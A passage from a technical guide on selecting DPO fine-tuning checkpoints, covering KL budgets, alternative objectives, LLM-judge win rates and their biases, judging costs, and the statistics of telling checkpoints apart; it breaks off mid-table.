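With a = 1 and b = 0.5, d* is e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the KL at the peak is d*² ≈ 7.4 nats. The budget depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it is the same whether the developer expresses the gain as a fraction or in percentage points.

The formula gives every curve the same shape relative to its peak, so a checkpoint at x times d* keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the peak gain.

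| KL relative to the KL at the peak | Share of the highest gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

The budget therefore doesn't have to be precise. If the true ratio of a to b is 2 and noisy win rates lead the developer to estimate 1.8 or 2.2, the budget comes out at 5.0 or 11.0 nats instead of 7.4. Either error reduces the gain by only about 2%. Setting the budget too low by some factor also reduces the gain less than setting it too high by the same factor, so a cautious developer can round down.

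The data must include checkpoints past the peak. If the win rate is still rising at the last checkpoint, the estimated location of the peak depends on a slight bend in a noisy curve and can be off by far more than a factor of two.

In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the logarithmic formula fitted the win rates well, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls with √KL, but they give little support for the logarithm itself. The choice between the two curves matters most for checkpoints far past the peak. A quadratic in d that starts from zero returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and the logarithmic curve at 7.4 times. Fitting both and comparing their peaks is a quick check on the budget.

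The fitted curves combine runs with different values of β. A KL budget based on such a curve assumes that quality depends on the model's KL from the reference model and not on how training reached it, so an early checkpoint at low β would be as good as a final checkpoint at higher β with the same KL. Fitting the curve to checkpoints from one run, or from a few runs with nearly the same settings, is safer.

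### Whether a budget carries over to another run

A developer who has already judged the checkpoints of one run can keep the best one. The budget saves money only on later runs, where it replaces the judge with sampling and two passes through the models. Its value therefore depends on whether judged quality still peaks at a similar KL when other parts of the training setup change.

The Pythia results suggest that the right KL budget depends on model size. With the same values of β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger models but a lower win rate, and its responses got worse soonest. A budget from the 6.9-billion-parameter model would probably be too high for the 1-billion-parameter model.

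The curve also depends on the training objective and the length penalty. IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline, so a KL limit taken from DPO might discard good IPO checkpoints. At the same low KL, the 2.8-billion-parameter model improved less with the length penalty than without it.

There is less evidence on whether a budget in nats would transfer between datasets. The replication with Gemma 2 2B can't show this, because it changed the dataset and the model together and because dialogue responses have different lengths from summaries.

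Nguyen and colleagues repeated the Reddit summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. With β at 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods they compared peaked after 30–40% of the data, somewhat later than the Pythia runs, which peaked in the first quarter of the epoch. Unlike in the Pythia experiments, the judge was a reward model that had also labelled the training pairs, and a different judge can move the peak.

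None of these studies measured how much quality is lost when a budget from one set-up is used in another. A budget may still transfer better than the learning rate and β, because it directly limits how far training moves the model from the reference. The learning rate and β transferred badly in the runs by Mahadik and colleagues. If the curve has the fitted shape, setting the budget up to a factor of two too high or too low loses at most 8% of the gain.

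Reusing the KL budget is reasonable for a new seed or a small change in learning rate. After a change of model, objective or dataset, the developer should judge a few checkpoints with KL above and below the old budget before relying on it.

### Training methods with a flatter decline

A KL budget matters less if the responses hardly get worse after their peak. IPO achieves this in part by giving each pair a target margin. Its loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it, so training pushes wider margins back toward 1. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 is a gap of 10 nats between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The target limits this gap only on the training pairs, so probability can still move to unseen responses.

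Nguyen and colleagues propose importance-sampled DPO, which multiplies the loss of each pair by a weight:

w = π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)

If the reference model generated the pairs, the weights correct for the difference between its distribution and the current model's, so the squared term again acts like a KL penalty. The method caps the weights because they can become extremely large. The cap is an extra setting to tune, and a higher cap lets the model move further from the reference model.

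The weights also slow training as the model moves away from the reference model. If the chosen response has lost 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected one 5, the weight is e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009, and the pair hardly affects the next update. In the summarization runs with β at 0.01, the model settled at a KL of about 30 nats (a √KL of about 5.5), and the win rate didn't decline over two epochs. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping without an evaluation set. With β at 0.1, though, their method moved the model further from the reference than the other methods did and reached a higher win rate.

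The gains were smaller outside that controlled test. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. These runs lasted one epoch, and the comparison covers only the final models.

ε-DPO, from Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjusts β for each pair instead. It combines the outputs of the current and reference models to estimate how well the model would separate the pair if β were slightly higher or lower. If a lower β would separate the two responses better, the method uses β/(1 + ε) for that pair. If a higher one would, it uses β/(1 − ε), and otherwise it leaves β alone. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

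Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on dialogues with four starting values of β and plotted the win rate of each model against its KL. The best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. ε-DPO also achieved more at the same KL than TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference model during training. (For such variants, the developer should measure the KL from the original SFT checkpoint, since the distance from a moving reference understates the total change.)

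This plot shows a better trade-off between KL and quality at the end of training, but not a flatter decline within a run. In a separate experiment with checkpoints every fifth of an epoch, a larger ε raised both the forward KL and the win rate faster. A developer who switches to ε-DPO therefore still needs to compare checkpoints. With IPO or importance-sampled DPO, keeping the last checkpoint loses little if judging a few checkpoints confirms that the curve is flat.

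### Comparing checkpoints at similar KL

A developer can also use the KL without fixing a limit. In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe how they chose a checkpoint in RLHF. They grouped the checkpoints by their KL from the SFT model and kept the one or two in each group with the highest reward on validation data. They then read 10 to 20 responses from each remaining candidate and chose the best checkpoint.

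Grouping the candidates by distance from the reference model guards against a reward model that gives high scores to bad responses far from the reference. If the developer took the highest scores overall, all the finalists might be that far away. Grouping ensures that at least one candidate from each distance reaches the final reading.

A developer can apply the procedure to DPO by scoring sampled responses with a separate reward model. The implicit reward can't replace that model's scores, because its average over a checkpoint's own samples is β times the KL. A run with 15 checkpoints might have five groups of three, which leaves five to ten candidates to read. Wang and colleagues don't report how the chosen checkpoints compared with the discarded ones, so they show the procedure in use but don't test whether it picks better checkpoints.

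## Choosing by judged samples

The most direct way to find the checkpoint that writes the best responses is to have every checkpoint answer the same prompts and let a judge, usually a strong language model, compare the answers. This takes more computing than reading a log, and the judge has its own biases. But the resulting win rate depends on the quality of the generated text, which a margin threshold or a KL budget doesn't measure.

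### The procedure

1. Set aside two groups of held-out prompts that resemble what users will ask. The selection prompts decide which checkpoint to keep, and the report prompts measure it afterwards.
2. Fix the decoding settings: the temperature, the limit on response length, the system prompt and the chat format.
3. Generate a response to every selection prompt from every checkpoint, including the SFT model.
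4. Choose one opponent, generate its responses once, and show the judge each pair of responses in both orders.
5. Correct the win rates for differences in length.
6. Rank the checkpoints, then run the winner on the report prompts.

The report prompts are necessary because the highest of several noisy win rates is, on average, too high. Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with other methods at each method's best epoch on AlpacaEval 2. They used the same 805 prompts to pick the best epoch and to report its win rate, so the reported win rates are probably a little too high.

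The decoding settings, including the length limit, should match deployment as closely as possible. Later DPO checkpoints often produce longer responses, so the limit may cut more of them off. A judge will usually mark down a response that stops mid-sentence, so the developer should record how many responses reach the limit at each checkpoint.

Established benchmarks handle these choices differently. The table shows the settings that Mahadik and colleagues used for their four chat benchmarks.

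| Benchmark | Opponent | Order of the two responses | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | The SFT checkpoint | Both orders | 0 |
| MT-Bench | The SFT checkpoint | Tested model always first | 0 to 0.7, by type of question |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 | One order, varied between prompts | 0 |
| Elo rating | A pool of other models | Both orders | 0.6 |

At temperature 0, a checkpoint gives practically the same response every time, so its score varies little between evaluations. For the Elo rating, both the tested model and the judge sampled their outputs, so a second evaluation of the same checkpoint would give a somewhat different score.

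The opponent should be about as good as the checkpoints. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement that raises a 50% win rate to 55% would raise a 95% win rate only to about 96%, which is much harder to detect. The SFT model is a convenient opponent because a win rate above 50% means DPO has helped. If most checkpoints beat it easily, a stronger outside model will separate them better.

### Two precedents

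Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used judged samples to choose checkpoints while training Llama 2 70B with DPO in rounds. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them itself, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair. The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

The team saved a checkpoint every 200 updates and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's responses to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. For the final results, they used 256 other prompts and GPT-4 as the judge instead of Claude 2. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the team counted the pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

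With 16 pairs per update, an epoch took about 248 updates in the first DPO round and 434 in the second. The team had only one or two checkpoints per epoch to choose from, so it could have missed a short peak between checkpoints.

In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) faced the same choice in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained models for several epochs on a few thousand synthetic examples and kept the checkpoint that did best on 100 held-out questions. The validation loss did not lead them to the best checkpoint, even though it tracks response quality more closely in SFT than in DPO.

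Their results also show a risk in taking selection prompts from the same source as the training data. With 4,000 training examples, their models won almost half of their comparisons with GPT-4 on held-out questions from the team's own pipeline. On AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts come from elsewhere, the length-corrected win rates against a reference model were 42.76% for Llama 3 8B and 36.70% for Mistral 7B. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, but a model can learn the style of one source of questions faster than it improves in general.

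### A fixed opponent or the previous checkpoint

Comparing each checkpoint with its predecessor, as Yuan and colleagues did, is a useful way to check during training whether the last 200 updates improved the responses. It is less suitable for ranking all the checkpoints, because a series of apparent improvements can end in a worse model. Suppose a judge ranks three checkpoints on three prompts as follows.

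| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Update 600 | Update 400 | Update 200 |
| Prompt 2 | Update 400 | Update 200 | Update 600 |
| Prompt 3 | Update 200 | Update 600 | Update 400 |

The checkpoint at update 200 beats the one at update 600 on two of the three prompts, even though comparing consecutive checkpoints suggests progress at each step. The checkpoint at 400 beats the one at 200 on two of the three prompts, and the one at 600 beats the one at 400 on two of three.

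Small declines in quality can also add up unnoticed. If every checkpoint wins 49% of its comparisons with the one before, no single result looks like a decline. After ten such steps, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the last checkpoint would win only 40% of its comparisons with the first. Random errors also accumulate, so the estimated difference between two checkpoints gets less certain with every step between them.

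Results from Yuan and colleagues allow a rough check on whether gains measured between successive models add up. Counting a tie as half a win, their first-round DPO model had a win rate of 67% against a baseline with supervised fine-tuning only, and their second-round model had a win rate of 68% against the first-round model. Together these figures predict a win rate of 81% for the second-round model against the baseline, but they measured 76%. With 256 prompts the gap could be chance, though a shortfall is what one would expect if some of the gains didn't add up.

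With a fixed opponent, each checkpoint gets one number on a common scale, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. The ranking may still depend on the opponent. For example, if the opponent's answers are short, a judge that favors detail may reward a checkpoint for writing longer answers but not for being accurate. A sensible compromise is to rank all the checkpoints against a fixed opponent and then compare the best two or three with each other.

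### What judging costs

The number of judge calls is

calls = checkpoints × prompts × 2

where the 2 stands for the two presentation orders. With 15 checkpoints and 200 selection prompts, the judge makes 6,000 comparisons. If each comparison takes 1,200 tokens of input (the instructions, the prompt and two responses) and 100 tokens of output, the total is 7.2 million input tokens and 0.6 million output tokens.

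Prices differ widely between models and change often. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, judging costs $14.40 for input and $6.00 for output, or about $20 in total. If the judge also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the total rises to about $80. The developer also has to generate 3,000 responses from the checkpoints and 200 from the opponent.

A developer can monitor the win rate during training by copying a saved checkpoint to another machine and judging it there while training continues. Yuan and colleagues' checks every 200 updates are an example. Barla and colleagues object that nobody can monitor the win rate during training, but their objection is about the resources it takes.

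Barla and colleagues also judged a checkpoint after every epoch, with Llama 3 70B as a local judge. For the 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging responses to 805 prompts took about 30 minutes on one GH200 GPU, or 1.25 hours on an older A100. Training a single model for an epoch took 3.61 hours, so one evaluation per epoch added roughly 14 to 35% to the training time, depending on the hardware. These evaluation times are for PEPO, which runs several models for every token it generates, so evaluating an ordinary DPO checkpoint should take less time.

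The objection is stronger when checkpoints are judged often. Judging 15 checkpoints per epoch at 30 minutes each would take 7.5 hours, about twice as long as the training. Using 200 prompts instead of 805 would cut this to a little under two hours. Judging a few widely spaced checkpoints first, and then only those near the best one, would reduce the time further.

Judging takes more compute relative to training when the models are small, because the judge uses the same amount whatever the size of the model it evaluates. In the main runs of Mahadik and colleagues, the 0.6-billion-parameter models took 234 GPU-hours to train and 410 to evaluate, while the 14-billion-parameter models took 2,809 to train and 614 to evaluate. These evaluations covered eleven benchmarks and used two judges, far more than choosing one checkpoint requires.

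### Errors the judge can make

Mahadik and colleagues cite earlier work on three weaknesses of language models as judges: they favour longer responses, they are influenced by which response comes first, and they prefer text like their own. A fourth problem arises if the judge also labelled the training pairs.

**Length.** DPO often makes responses longer as training continues, so a judge that rewards length will tend to favour later checkpoints even if their content hasn't improved. One correction is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

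log-odds of winning = a + c · log(length of response / length of opponent's response)

All checkpoints share the same c, but each has its own a. The regression therefore estimates c from the differences between prompts, which keeps the effect of length separate from the effect of more training. A checkpoint's corrected win rate is σ(a), its predicted win rate at equal length.

Suppose c is 0.8. A late checkpoint wins 62% of the time with responses 1.5 times as long as the opponent's, and an early one wins 58% with responses 1.05 times as long. If the length ratio is the same on every prompt, the corrected win rates are 54% for the late checkpoint and 57% for the early one, so the early checkpoint now ranks higher.

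The correction can make a large difference. In one experiment by Kaur and colleagues, a Mistral 7B model won 35.08% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 before the correction and 29.77% after it. The correction can also change which model ranks higher. On the team's main dataset, the model trained on 2,000 examples led the one trained on 4,000 by 40.83% to 40.74% before the correction and trailed it by 36.18% to 36.70% afterwards, though both gaps are too small to matter in themselves.

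Some long responses are better because they are more complete, and the correction penalizes those too. If the corrected and uncorrected rankings disagree, the developer should read some of the longer responses to see whether the extra text is useful.

**Position bias.** Suppose a judge picks the first response in 20% of comparisons regardless of content, and otherwise prefers the checkpoint 60% of the time. The checkpoint's win rate is then 68% when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. Averaging both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but the resulting 58% is still 2 points closer to 50% than the judge's real preference of 60% is.

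If the checkpoint's answer always comes first, as in MT-Bench, the bias raises every checkpoint's win rate. The checkpoints may still rank correctly, but a win rate above 50% no longer shows that a checkpoint is better than the opponent. Using one random order per prompt avoids this systematic advantage and takes half as many calls as judging both orders, but it adds noise.

A high share of split verdicts is a warning sign. When Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare successive models, 33 to 40% of the prompts ended in a tie, counting as ties all pairs on which its verdicts in the two orders disagreed. A much higher share is a reason to doubt that the judge can tell the checkpoints apart.

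**Preference for its own style.** If the judge and the opponent belong to the same model family, the judge may underrate every checkpoint by a similar amount, which hardly affects the ranking. The bias is more harmful when training moves the checkpoints towards the judge's style. For example, GPT-4 wrote some of the responses in UltraFeedback, so training on that dataset may make a model sound more like GPT-4. A GPT-4 judge may then score later checkpoints higher partly for that reason. It is safer to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of the training data.

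Choosing a checkpoint with the same judge that labelled the training pairs is circular, because DPO trains the model to match that judge's preferences, including its mistakes. The judge's score may be the sum of true quality and points for features that only this judge rewards.

| Checkpoint | True quality | Points for the judge's own tastes | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
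| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The second checkpoint is the best, but the third gets the highest score from the judge because training has kept raising the part of the score that reflects the judge's own tastes. The score eventually falls, so the curve looks like an ordinary peak and doesn't reveal the error.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same reward model to score the training pairs and judge the samples. This is reasonable in a controlled study, where that model defines true quality, but a developer should avoid it when choosing a model for real users. Yuan and colleagues had the trained model score its own pairs, so they used Claude 2 and GPT-4 as judges. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored, and used Llama 3 as the judge, although it was from the same family as one of the models they tested.

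### How closely two judges agree

Mahadik and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 4 31B evaluate the same responses with the same instructions. At each model size, they ranked nine combinations of learning rate and β by each judge's scores. The table gives the rank correlations between the two judges.

| Model size (billion parameters) | All four benchmarks | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Elo |
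|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

From 1.7 billion parameters up, the judges produced nearly the same overall ranking. They agreed less on some individual benchmarks, such as MT-Bench for the two largest models, so averaging over several benchmarks evidently cancels out some of each judge's quirks.

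At 0.6 billion parameters, the judges' overall rankings had little in common. Their correlation was −0.27, which is compatible with no relationship when there are only nine combinations. On the Elo rating, the judges' top fives shared one combination, the smallest overlap possible with nine. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the responses of such small models may be too similar in quality for the judges to distinguish. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are also very similar, perhaps more similar than runs with different settings, so two judges might agree less about them than they did about the larger models.

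High agreement makes it unlikely that a ranking reflects the quirks of one judge, but it doesn't rule out shared biases. If both judges favor long answers, they will agree and choose a checkpoint whose answers are too long. Both rankings also used the same prompts and opponents, so any distortion from those would affect both.

The scoring method can matter as much as the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 ranked the combinations differently from the other three chat benchmarks, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.42, while those three agreed closely with one another. The judge in AlpacaEval 2 answers with a single token, without giving reasons. Mahadik and colleagues think this may make it more sensitive to the wording of the instructions, but they didn't test this. The disagreement didn't change their overall choice for the model, but someone using only AlpacaEval 2 might have chosen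 differently.

### Chat quality and test scores can favour different models

A judge of chat responses may not choose the model that is best at mathematics or factual questions. The next table shows which learning rate, in millionths, gave the highest average on the chat benchmarks and which gave the highest on the static benchmarks in Mahadik and colleagues' main runs.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Best for chat | Best for static benchmarks |
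|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14 | 0.4 | 4 |

At 4 billion parameters, the best rate for the static benchmarks was five times the best rate for chat, and for the two largest models it was ten times as high. Several of these values are at the edge of the range the team tried, so the true best rates could be further apart.

The static benchmarks also disagreed with each other, partly because they test different abilities, from physical common sense to arithmetic. The average rank correlation between two of them ranged from −0.10 to 0.27 depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 between two chat benchmarks. Format may also contribute to their disagreement with the chat scores, because the team ran all but one static benchmark as plain text completion rather than in the chat format people would use.

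These results come from finished runs. Stopping earlier moves the weights less, as a lower learning rate does, so chat quality might also peak at an earlier checkpoint than test scores within one run. Nobody has shown this, but the possibility is a good reason to decide what the model is for before looking at any scores. For a chat assistant, Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing by several chat benchmarks and checking each static benchmark separately for a decline.

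### Capability tests as a floor

A developer can combine win rates with capability tests by first rejecting any checkpoint that scores more than a set amount below the SFT model on any important test, then picking the checkpoint with the highest win rate among the rest. The permitted drop should be larger than the noise in the test. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a limit of one point would reject some checkpoints by chance.

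An average can hide a decline that a floor would catch. The larger model in *Thomson*, a 2026 report on adapting open models for legal and other professional work, averaged 78.5 over all benchmarks, up from 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from. But its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3. DPO was only one part of the training that produced these changes. A law firm might accept the lower coding score, but a developer of programming tools would not.

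### Tasks with answers that a program can check

For some tasks the developer doesn't need a judge. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one, run generated code against tests, or check whether an agent changed the right database record. These checks aren't biased towards a particular length or style, and they take very little compute. However, wrong code can still pass a test, and a correct answer can fail because its format is unexpected.

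The average reward of one response per prompt tells the developer how the model will perform when it has a single attempt. Reward@k extends this to k attempts:

reward@k = average over prompts of E[ max( r(y₁), …, r(y_k) ) ]

where y₁ to y_k are k separate samples for the same prompt and r is the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model solves a given problem with probability p, the value for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

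Suppose one checkpoint has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a reward@1 of 0.5, but with four attempts the first has a reward@4 of 0.94 and the second stays at 0.5. The two are equally good for a product that shows users one answer, but the first is a much better starting point for reinforcement learning. Measuring reward@k at intermediate checkpoints, rather than only before and after DPO as *Thomson* did, would show when the variety of successful answers begins to shrink.

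### Reward models as a first filter

Scoring open-ended responses with a reward model takes less compute than having an LLM judge compare them in pairs. The reward model scores each response separately, so presentation order doesn't matter, and it generates no text. For 15 checkpoints and 200 prompts, it needs 3,000 short passes instead of 6,000 judge calls.

Reward models also tend to favour longer responses, and they are least reliable for checkpoints far from the reference model. It is reasonable to score all 15 checkpoints with a reward model and send the best five to the language-model judge, with at least one early checkpoint among them. The judge then makes 2,000 comparisons. As with any other judge, the reward model should not be the one that labelled the training pairs.

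### Reading the responses

Human readers are too slow to rank 15 checkpoints, but they can check whether the judge's choice makes sense. The developer can take the two leading checkpoints, hide which response came from which, and have someone who knows the intended use pick the better response for a few dozen prompts. If the reader often disagrees with the judge, the reasons for the disagreements matter more than how many there are. The reader may notice that the judge's preferred checkpoint states guesses as facts, opens every answer with the same sentence or refuses harmless requests.

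Human readers can usefully start with the pairs on which two judges disagree, or on which one judge changed its verdict with the order. Mahadik and colleagues advise targeted human assessment when two judges rank the candidates differently and the decision has serious consequences. Yuan and colleagues ran a human comparison alongside GPT-4's and did the reading themselves. Outside readers are preferable when available, because developers often recognise their own model's style and know which result they want.

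## How many comparisons it takes to tell checkpoints apart

Even with an unbiased judge, a win rate is an estimate that varies with the choice of prompts. With a few hundred prompts, this random error can easily be larger than the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints. Using more prompts reduces the error, and so does comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt.

### The error in a win rate

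If a checkpoint wins on a share p of n independently chosen prompts, the standard error of its win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Yuan and colleagues judged their checkpoints on 253 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points near 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction. If a second checkpoint answers 253 different prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is √2 times as large, about 4.4 points.

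The number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference per prompt. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For separate sets of prompts and win rates near 50%, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 4,400 prompts per checkpoint.

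Choosing a checkpoint takes less evidence than proving that it is better. Suppose one checkpoint is truly 3 points better than another and the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. The worse one will score higher about 17% of the time, so picking the higher-scoring one loses only half a point on average. A few hundred prompts are often enough to choose sensibly, but not to claim that the chosen checkpoint beats the runner-up.

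### Using the same prompts for every checkpoint

Some prompts are easy to win against a given opponent and others are hard. If all checkpoints answer the same prompts, much of this variation cancels out when the developer compares them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the error from the difference on each question:

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here dᵢ is checkpoint A's score on prompt i minus checkpoint B's, and d̄ is the average difference. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the verdicts on 253 prompts are as follows.

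| | B beats the opponent | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats the opponent | 104 | 36 | 140 |
| A loses | 25 | 88 | 113 |
| Total | 129 | 124 | 253 |

Checkpoint A leads by 11 wins, or 4.3 points. The difference is +1 on 36 prompts, −1 on 25 and 0 on the rest, which gives a paired standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.4 unpaired. The lead is still only 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

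In this example V is about 0.24, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,100 prompts. If the verdicts differed on only 10% of prompts, as they might for two very similar checkpoints, about 860 prompts would be enough. With 200 prompts and V at 0.24, a developer can reliably detect only differences of nearly 10 points or more.

The example agrees with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). In comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of the difference was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. The tests had right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold as well for judged responses.

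Miller also gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference, but the calculation contains a slip. The stated correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5, but the variance used, 1/9, corresponds to a correlation of one third. At 0.5, the variance would be 1/12 and 727 questions would be enough. Both figures assume scores without random variation from sampled responses, so a developer with win-or-lose verdicts needs more prompts.

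Developers can also compare two checkpoints directly. Yuan and colleagues did this for two SFT models, one of which had trained on additional examples of judging responses. On 256 prompts, the model with the additional training won 30.5% of the comparisons, lost 30.9% and tied the rest. With a tie counted as half a win, its win rate was 49.8% with a standard error of 2.4 points, so the data are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 45% to 55%.

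The formula treats each prompt as one independent observation. A developer who judges both presentation orders should average the two verdicts before applying the formula, because 253 prompts judged twice are not 506 independent prompts. Prompts about the same document are not independent either. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and grouped data.

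### Several responses to each prompt

Part of the error comes from the choice of prompts and part from the randomness of the sampled responses. Judging several responses per prompt reduces only the second part. Miller writes the variance of the difference as

V = ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K

if each checkpoint answers every prompt K times. The term ω² is how much the true difference between the checkpoints varies from prompt to prompt, and the σ² terms are how much each one's score varies between responses to the same prompt. The table shows what it takes to detect a 3-point difference if ω² is 0.02 and both σ² are 0.125.

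| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Judged responses per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,355 | 2,355 |
| 4 | 720 | 2,880 |
| 16 | 311 | 4,976 |

Sampling extra responses per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the total amount of judging. Developers with plenty of prompts should use a new one for each comparison, and those with only a few hundred realistic prompts should sample several responses to each.

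Wang found that the randomness of responses was usually the larger part of the error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores the pairing, 8 points if it uses the pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages responses to each problem.

Sampling at temperature 0 makes the score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a checkpoint's chance of winning at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. One third of the variance of a single verdict then comes from the prompts and two thirds from the sampling. If at temperature 0 the checkpoint always wins the prompts it won more than half the time at temperature 1, and always loses the others, the total variance is the same but all of it comes from the prompts. Miller therefore advises against lowering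 the temperature just to reduce noise.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The checkpoint with the highest score probably benefited from luck with the selection prompts. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest score will exceed their true win rate by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 4.8 points with 253 prompts, so the run would seem to have a clear peak even though its quality never changed.

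Using the same prompts for all checkpoints makes this bias smaller. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the average excess is

1.54 · SE · √(1 − ρ)

which is 3.4 points when ρ is 0.5. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't help any checkpoint win.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures the bias from choosing and evaluating a checkpoint on the same questions, using 75 SFT runs. The team split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on the questions used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the others, so almost all of the apparent gain came from reusing the questions.

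The developer therefore needs to measure the winner again on the report prompts, along with the final checkpoint and the SFT model. Comparing the winner with the final checkpoint shows whether choosing a checkpoint improved the responses, and comparing it with the SFT model shows whether DPO did. If the winner scores poorly and the developer switches to the runner-up, the report prompts have been used for selection, and the developer needs a fresh set to measure the new choice.

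### What more selection data gained in SFT

The same September 2026 study also tested how much a larger selection set helps. The main analysis covers 60 SFT runs on mathematics, with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each. The team kept the checkpoints and test questions fixed and varied only the number of examples used for selection, from 32 up to the full set, which had 305 to 313. They repeated this with 200 random orderings of the examples.

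The table compares three rules for choosing a checkpoint. The first keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers, and the second keeps the one whose answers most often match the most common answer across all checkpoints. The third keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Differences in test accuracy are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Rule | Full set compared with 32 examples | Full set, compared with lowest loss | Full set, compared with final checkpoint |
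|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement between checkpoints | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

The first two rules worked better with more data, and both beat selection by loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the final checkpoint. With only 32 examples, choosing by correct answers gave a model 0.31 points worse than the final one, although the interval for that difference included zero. Selecting a checkpoint with a small set may therefore be worse than keeping the final one.

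The team found the same pattern in 12 new runs on common-sense questions. Going from 32 to 1,024 selection questions raised the test accuracy of the first rule's choice by 0.87 points. That choice scored 1.05 points higher than the lowest-loss checkpoint but only 0.09 points higher than the final one (interval −0.06 to 0.22).

The warning about small selection sets should apply to DPO too, because the problem is sampling error, which doesn't depend on the training method. The result for the final checkpoint may not hold for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO runs with a low β can get much worse after an early peak, which makes the final checkpoint easier to beat. The SFT study also used a different kind of scoring, comparing short answers with an answer key. The agreement rule has no direct equivalent for open-ended responses, because they are almost never identical.

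### Choosing when the scores are close

Suppose a DPO run has the following win rates on 253 prompts. The last column averages each checkpoint with its two neighbours.

| Update | Win rate | Three-checkpoint average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52.2% | – |
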